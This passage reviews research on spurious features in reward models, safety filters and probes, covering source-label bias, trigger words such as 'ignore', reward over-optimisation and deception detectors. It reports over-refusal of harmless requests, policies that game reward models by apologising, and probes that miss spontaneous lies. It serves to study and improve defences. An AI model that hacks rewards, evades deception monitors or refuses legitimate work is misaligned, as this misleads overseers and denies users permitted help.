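An updated discriminator can forget earlier failures. If the small model stops inventing facts for a while and starts refusing to answer, the latest data contain only refusals, and the penalty for invented facts may fade. Peng and Billard observed this constraint forgetting in robots and used a memory buffer to counter it. Ma and colleagues apply much the same remedy by filling half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent steps. In their example, the current model shows a habit 20% of the time, but recent versions showed it 50% of the time. The mixture lowers the habit's extra reward from 2.77 to 2.01, so a brief drop in the habit's frequency has less effect on the reward.

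With the same amount of discriminator training, the buffer raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points across two small models and three judges. All 24 comparisons favoured it, but they were far from independent because they shared prompts and reference answers. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once with the buffer, compared with six times without it.

### When the critic sees only the answer

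Cai and colleagues applied the adversarial game to reasoning. Their critic is a language model that reads an expert's answer and the policy's answer, writes out its reasoning, and then says which answer is the expert's or declares a tie. The same network serves as both critic and policy. The table gives accuracy in percent for the first two tasks. For poetry, it gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one.

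| Task and model size | Copying expert answers | Adversarial critic | Reward from a true checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine four numbers to make 24, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics problems, 7 billion | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poems, 7 billion | 5.9 | 25.0 | Not available |

The trained critic could also pick good answers. Using it to choose among 16 attempts at each mathematics problem in a knockout tournament raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.6% to 53.6%. The critic had therefore learned something about correctness, although its labels recorded only the source of each answer.

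In the mathematics task, the critic sees the policy's answer without the reasoning that led to it, and the expert's answer is only the final result. This probably helped the critic learn to judge correctness, because bare results offer few stylistic clues and checking the mathematics is one of the few ways left to tell them apart. Poems contain many more such clues, and in the poetry task the rewards of both policy and critic kept oscillating, although quality still rose overall. Cai and colleagues add that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training.

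One experiment removed the store of past answers that supplies half of the critic's practice, though none tested a frozen critic. The smallest model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with plain copying. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward swung widely, apparently because the policy was cycling through tricks that the critic had forgotten. Eventually, the critic judged nearly everything a tie and learning stopped.

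### Safety training on pairs from two sources

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that source labels can damage safety. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They kept the same 10,000 prompts and changed only where the answers came from. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. In another, the model being trained wrote several answers and an existing reward model picked the best and the worst.

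The origin of the training answers made almost no difference on five tests of general ability, but it made a large difference to safety. Wang and colleagues measured how often each model gave a fully harmful response to 100 requests from a standard set of attacks. Models trained only on their own answers gave the fewest such responses, and models whose preferred answers came directly from people or stronger models gave the most.

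The training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote one answer in each pair, but fell slowly when the model wrote both. In the pairs with a GPT-4o answer, a linear classifier could also separate preferred from rejected answers by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models trained on these pairs had learned surface features of GPT-4o's writing instead of a rule about harm.

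The two versions also differ in their labels, since only the second used a reward model's judgement. A third version, in which the reward model chose the best and worst answers from a pool written by six or eleven different models, helps to separate the two explanations. Its results were better than with direct pairing but worse than with the model's own answers. Labels that reflect quality therefore seem to help, and so does removing the difference in source.

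Sun and van der Schaar (2024) warned of this danger earlier in *Inverse-RLignment*, which aims to train reward models from demonstrations without human comparisons. Comparing demonstrations with the model's own samples, they argued, invites reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without the quality the score is meant to measure. They instead take both sides of each pair from the same model, before and after it is fine-tuned on the demonstrations. This removes many signs of where each text came from, but any habit the model picks up during fine-tuning still distinguishes the two sides.

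### Over-optimisation with accurate labels

A policy can exploit a reward model even when the labels are about quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As a policy trained against a small reward model, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose, peaked and then fell. Bigger reward models and more data delayed the decline. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model worked much like stopping early, and didn't improve the large-model score that the policy could reach at a given distance from the original.

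*Sail into the Headwind*, from 2024, gives a theoretical reason why that penalty isn't enough. If a poor kind of answer appears in only one comparison and happens to win it, it will look excellent in the data. The penalty depends on how far the policy moves from the original model, not on how much evidence supports each score, so it gives little protection if the original model already writes such answers fairly often. The paper proves that several methods of this type can produce a bad policy even when it stays close to the original model.

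More recent tests have found the same weakness in other media. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) paired images that people had marked as sound with images for the same prompt that had visible structural faults. None of the existing reward models tested consistently scored the faulty image lower, and some often gave both images the same score. Training a policy against such a score does not push it to avoid the faults.

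For text, reward models' best-known weaknesses are length and formatting. Wang and colleagues review work in which models learned that longer answers, bullet points or emojis tend to win. The benchmark RM-Bench, as *RightDiff* (2026) describes it, therefore includes some answers with planted errors and others made to look more polished, so a reward model can do well only by judging the content. Another test is to paraphrase the answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences on its own pairs held up under paraphrasing, which is decent evidence that those preferences didn't depend on phrasing. But the answers in each pair were already similar in wording, so the result is little evidence of how reward models behave when trained or tested on answers from very different writers.

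### Pairs that differ in one respect

If a habit is equally common among preferred and rejected answers, the ratio in the formula is 1 and its logarithm is zero. So a reward model won't learn to reward restated questions if it is trained on pairs in which both answers restate the question or neither does.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to improve a smaller model's answers while changing as little as possible, and used the revised answers as the preferred ones. With 32,000 such pairs and a modified training objective, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 7.65 points on a hard general benchmark, closing 45% of its gap to GPT-4-turbo. These pairs also worked better than pairs in which GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answer from scratch. Revision can still leave its own pattern in the preferred answers, such as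 greater length if the reviser usually adds a sentence.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced causal augmentation, which adds two kinds of pairs to the training data. The first kind pairs an answer with a version that a language model has made better or worse in one respect that matters, such as accuracy. The second kind pairs answers that differ only in respects that shouldn't matter, and labels them a tie. Training on ties pushes the reward gap for a stylistic difference directly towards zero, without relying on the style being balanced in the data. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%. A person or model must first decide which respects matter, just as TRAIL's designer had to supply data in which only the irrelevant features differed.

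Video researchers have tried a third kind of comparison. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fake it till You Make it*, train reward models for images and video to separate a few hundred good examples from the generator's own output, without human comparisons. *CoRe* (2026) warns that a discriminator trained on real and generated videos can rely on traces of the generator that no viewer would care about. The paper adds real videos of low quality, for example with unsteady motion, and trains the reward model to rank good real videos above them as well. Both sides of that comparison are real, so traces of the generator can't help the model tell them apart. The comparison also stays informative when generated videos become hard to tell from real ones, which is when comparing those two is least informative. The original comparison remains in the training objective, though, so the model still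 rewards videos for looking real.

A simpler precaution is to choose the discriminator's inputs. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) bases its reward on eight named features of an answer, including ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, its mix of topics and its length. An engineer can read the weights and notice if length dominates. However, the reward can't respond to anything these features leave out.

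### What human labels add

When a person compares two answers, the label depends on their content. If readers don't care whether an answer restates the question, answers that do and answers that don't each win about half of the comparisons between them, and the reward gap is zero, even if the expert restates the question four times as often as the model. A reader can also prefer the model's answer to the expert's, whereas source labels always rank the expert's higher. In the garden example, this is like asking the owner about each flagged place and learning that the flowers are forbidden and the ditch isn't. There is then no need to infer a rule from a difference in behaviour, and the parallel with learned constraints no longer holds.

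Human labels limit the reward model to features that people actually favour, but optimisation can still make a slightly favoured feature appear in most answers. Suppose readers choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(60/40), only about 0.4. If 20% of the original model's answers are long, training with β = 0.1 raises that share to 93.5%.

Some developers have people judge harm separately from helpfulness. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues collected one set of labels for which answer was more helpful and another for which was more harmful. They trained a reward model on the first set and a cost model on the second, then trained the policy to maximise reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. An adjustable weight λ enforced the limit, as in the inner solver of ICL. Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers from a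 7-billion-parameter model fell from about half to under 3% on their test prompts.

Pairwise labels leave the constant c undetermined, so a cost model trained only on them can predict which of two answers is worse but not whether either is acceptable. Dai and colleagues therefore also asked people whether each answer was harmful, and trained the cost model to be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. These labels set the boundary at zero, whereas ICL has to estimate the boundary from where the expert went.

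Even so, a network trained on such labels may learn an easier way to fit them. Wang and colleagues cite work in which stock refusal phrases, such as "I apologize", became markers of a preferred answer. A policy can then raise its safety score by apologising, whatever it goes on to say.

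## Safety filters that learn the look of harmful requests

A safety filter is a classifier that blocks or flags requests to a language model or answers from it. To build one, a developer collects harmful and harmless examples and trains the classifier to separate them. With equal amounts of each, the garden robot's formula applies again, and the best score for a text is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the harmful examples to its frequency among the harmless ones. Anything more common among the harmful examples therefore raises the score, even if it isn't dangerous.

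Some harmful examples come from red-teamers, who attack a model on purpose so that its developer can find weaknesses. Others are synthetic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic uses a language model without safety training to write harmful requests and answers. A developer can also save harmful answers its own model gave users.

### When the label records the author

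A safety filter has the same fault as a learned constraint if the developer labels messages by source, for example by marking every message from a red-teaming session as harmful. The session will include harmless warm-up questions, just as the robot's runs include long stretches of lawn.

Correct labels don't fully remove the problem. Suppose a developer takes its harmful examples from its own model's recorded failures and its harmless ones from answers that people wrote. Even if every label is correct, the classifier can reproduce them all by recognising the model's prose, and it will then flag the model's harmless answers too. Authorship no longer affects the score if the developer includes enough of the model's harmless answers that the model wrote the same share of both sets.

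Ordinary dataset bias can remain even when the same people wrote both the harmful and the harmless examples. People who attack chatbots use the word "ignore" more than other users do, so a classifier may learn to treat the word as proof of an attack. To correct this, the developer needs harmless examples that contain "ignore".

If a filter has learned to recognise the people who wrote its training examples, testing it on new examples from the same people won't reveal the problem. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tested Anthropic's later filters on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training.

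### Trigger words

Prompt injection is an attack that slips instructions into a text so that a language model obeys the attacker instead of its developer. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, tested whether detectors of such attacks react to single words. They built a test set called NotInject in three steps:

1. Rank all words by frequency in a collection of known attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, and pick those that rank much higher among the attacks.
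2. Have GPT-4o-mini, and then three people with security expertise, remove words that have no particular connection with attacks.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write harmless prompts containing one, two or three of the remaining trigger words, 113 of each, and check all 339 with the model and by hand.

Each of the four open-source detectors tested wrongly flagged more than 40% of these harmless prompts. One of them, ProtectAIv2, flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, and its attention weights were extremely high for "ignore". A commercial detector and a general safety filter did much better on NotInject but were weaker at catching real attacks.

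Li and Liu then trained their own detector, InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard. After training it in the ordinary way, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts using the flagged tokens, then added these to the training data. The finished detector averaged over 83% accuracy across ordinary requests, attacks and NotInject, 30.8% ahead of the best open-source competitor.

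That result may overstate how well the repair works. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training prompts and the NotInject test, apparently from the same instructions, so InjecGuard may partly have learned that text in GPT-4o-mini's style is harmless. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) adds a better check by using harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections, and reports that detectors flag those too. It states that no known published repair removes false alarms on such prompts.

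Some recent general safety filters raise few false alarms on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite flagged 2 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three, which suggests that the effects of trigger words add up. Qwen3Guard flagged none and 4, respectively, and the paper's own filter, LLaDA-Guard, flagged no prompts. But these filters look for harmful content in general, so "ignore" was unlikely to be a strong clue, and a perfect score here doesn't show that a filter can tell an injection from a harmless prompt.

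### Harmless questions that models refuse

Language models without a separate filter also refuse harmless requests. XSTest, a 2023 benchmark for this over-refusal, includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Another benchmark, OR-Bench, followed in 2024. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on prompts from ten public test sets and found the classic over-refusal benchmarks close to saturated, so they are no longer very informative about current models.

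Specialist subjects still cause many refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts at several levels of risk. The models refused the harmless prompts, which were legitimate research requests, 20% of the time, and three models refused more than half of them. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, which is hard to explain if its refusals tracked risk.

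A refusal rate on harmful requests means little without the rate on harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports both for biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused similar shares of the toxin sequences (83% and 76%), but Sonnet 5 refused more than five times as many of the harmless ones (38% versus 7%).

### Filters that read a model's activations

Another kind of filter, called a probe, classifies a text using a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. A probe can be as simple as a weighted sum of these numbers, so it takes almost no compute to run. Developers hope that the model already represents harmfulness internally and that the probe will find it.

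Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this on open models from three families. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary prompts. On unseen prompts from the same two collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from other collections.

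In the main experiment, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous part of each harmful prompt with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions. The table shows the share of these harmless prompts that were flagged for two test collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, so every flag is a false alarm.

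| Model | AdvBench, old phrasing | AdvBench, reworded | HarmBench, old phrasing | HarmBench, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0% |

The probes were mostly detecting how the harmful collections phrased their requests. They also reacted to trigger words, flagging 40–80% of XSTest's harmless questions.

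Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is inherent in probing, because changing the type of classifier or the layer it read made little difference. But in every case the harmful prompts came from one collection and the harmless prompts from another, and no harmless prompt imitated the phrasing of the harmful ones, so any classifier could have exploited those differences. The experiment is strong evidence against this choice of training data but weaker evidence against probes. When the researchers asked the language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. But that test used only the original collections, so it doesn't show that the models would have passed the bread test.

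Better training data seems to help. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their harmless examples included deliberate look-alikes, such as questions about how a past breach happened or requests to check code for vulnerabilities. Security experts selected and labelled both the short attacks and the short look-alikes, so a probe is less able to tell them apart by their source. The table compares the chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job.

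| Harmless test data | Flagged by the probe | Flagged by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |

These rates are far below those in the bread test, but the prompts are different. The probes in the main comparison were also all trained on look-alikes, so that comparison doesn't show how much the look-alikes helped. Someone asking harmless security questions would still trigger the probe almost ten times as often as someone asking for ordinary coding help. Kramár and colleagues accept this difference in their overall error measure, which gives a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times the weight of one on a security question.

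Length can cause false alarms too. One of their other probes flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts but 82% of very long ones. This probe scores a text by its highest-scoring tokens, and a long text is more likely to contain a token that scores high by chance.

Researchers often obtain lies by instructing a model to deceive, so a probe trained to detect lies may instead learn to detect the effects of the instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive and tested them on models that deceived without being told to.

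In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter one. When the researchers compared each lie with a truthful answer from the same example, instructed lies scored higher at least 90% of the time, while spontaneous lies did so 53–72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A detector that responds to the instruction to lie would produce this pattern, but the researchers caution that the missed lies were subtle, which could also explain it. The results concern missed lies rather than false alarms, but they show that accuracy on instructed lies is poor evidence of accuracy on spontaneous ones.

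### What a flag is worth

Harmful requests are rare, so even a filter with a low error rate can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 4,995 | 5,094 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 94,905 | 94,906 |

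Only 99 of the 5,094 flagged requests, about 2%, are harmful. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise that share to 9%, and a rate of 0.1% would raise it to about half.

Suppose the developer retrains the filter on this traffic. Reading it all would be expensive, so the developer labels every flagged request harmful and every other request harmless. If the new filter trains only on these labels, the best it can do is copy the old one. A perfect copy would score 100% against the labels, which looks like success.

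Mixing in the original training data can make the problem worse. Suppose all the false alarms contained a trigger word and no unflagged request did. The original data had 10,000 harmful examples, 40% with a trigger word, and 10,000 harmless examples, 1% with one. In real traffic, 40% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless requests contain a trigger word. The table shows how much a trigger word adds to the score of a classifier that uses no other feature.

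| Training data | Harmful examples with a trigger word | Harmless examples with a trigger word | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 40% | 1% | 40 | 3.7 |
| With traffic labelled by the old filter | 60% | 0.1% | about 630 | 6.4 |
| With traffic labelled by people | 40% | 4.6% | 8.6 | 2.2 |

The old filter labels thousands of harmless requests with trigger words as harmful, so the new filter learns the same mistake and makes it with more confidence. The robot's memory buffer preserved the flag on the ditch in much the same way. If people label the requests instead, the ratio drops close to its real value of 8. They wouldn't need to read all the traffic, because nearly all the mistakes are among the 5,094 flagged requests. Reading a random sample of 200 of those would expose the problem immediately, because only about four would be harmful.

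### Harmless examples from the same writer

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to train a filter without these faults. The constitution is a list of topics in plain language, some harmful and some harmless. For chemical weapons, the harmful topics include buying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues produced their training data like this:

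1. A language model without safety training writes requests on both kinds of topic, and then writes answers to them.
2. Other steps translate and paraphrase the examples, so that both sets contain many styles.
3. Harmless texts from outside contractors join the harmless set.
4. A language model learns to separate the two sets.

Because the same model writes both the harmful and the harmless examples, its style reveals little about the label. The contractors' texts have no harmful counterpart, so the two sets don't fully match in style.

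Including the synthetic harmless examples improved the detection of attacks by more than 40% under fixed limits on false alarms, even though the training data contained the contractors' texts either way. Leaving out just one category, whether ordinary chemistry, ordinary topics outside chemistry, or dangerous topics outside chemistry, also made the filters worse. More variation in style generally improved detection.

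In preliminary experiments, the researchers looked for harmless categories that one version refused too often, added them to the constitution and retrained, which reduced false alarms. Unlike retraining on flags nobody has read, this required someone to decide first that the refusals were mistakes. Adding harmless look-alikes can also make training worse if their labels are unreliable. For the chemical-weapons filters, the researchers left out one set of supposedly harmless examples because they were too close to the harmful topics and made the training data noisier.

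A filter can inherit bias from the model it is built from. Filters built from a model that already had safety training did worse than filters built from one without it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that safety training may, for example, have taught the model to treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, even though the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

The following table gives the published refusal figures for Anthropic's traffic.

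| System | Harmful subjects | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% of traffic |
| Improved version, 2025 | The same | About 1.74% |
| Narrower version, 2025 | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter |
| Earlier design, as measured in 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.073% |
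| Successor, 2026 | The same | 0.050% |

The large drop after the prototype can't be attributed to the harmless examples alone, because the researchers also changed the thresholds, the amount of data and the underlying model. The 0.38 points represent only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

The 0.073% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the earlier design is a closer comparison for their 0.05% than the 2025 figure of 0.38% that they use. By that standard, refusals fell by about a third. The successor's main gains were that it took about a thirtieth as much compute to run as the earlier design and that red-teamers found serious weaknesses less than a third as often.

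In the successor, a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier, so a suspicious score leads to a second check before any refusal. The second check matters because the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did.

The probe's training also addresses a labelling problem like the one with the robot runs that mixed shortcuts and stumbles. The label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must score each token as it appears. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by e^z, where z is the probe's current score at that position. A position scoring 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3, so the harmless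 opening hardly affects training. They also average the score over 16 tokens, which keeps a single trigger word from causing a flag.

Even a 0.05% refusal rate is weak evidence of how many flags are correct, because it counts justified refusals too. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful and the filter catches it, about 1 flag in 50 is correct. This 2% share is the same as in the example with the 5% false-alarm rate.

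A low average false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate in one field. The 2025 chemical-weapons filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If 1 request in 1,000 were as advanced as the GPQA questions, these false alarms would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. Larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues attribute them to the filters' limited ability in chemistry.

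Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with safeguards that blocked nearly all biology requests and had a less capable model answer them instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives but considered the possible misuse too dangerous. The safeguards could have a large effect on harmless work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a version of the same graduate-level test, fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as failures.

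In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the filter. In its own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. That figure covers all diverted requests, not just harmless ones, so it doesn't measure how much the false-alarm rate fell. Everyday questions about symptoms and lab results should benefit most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked because they can be used for both medicine and weapons.
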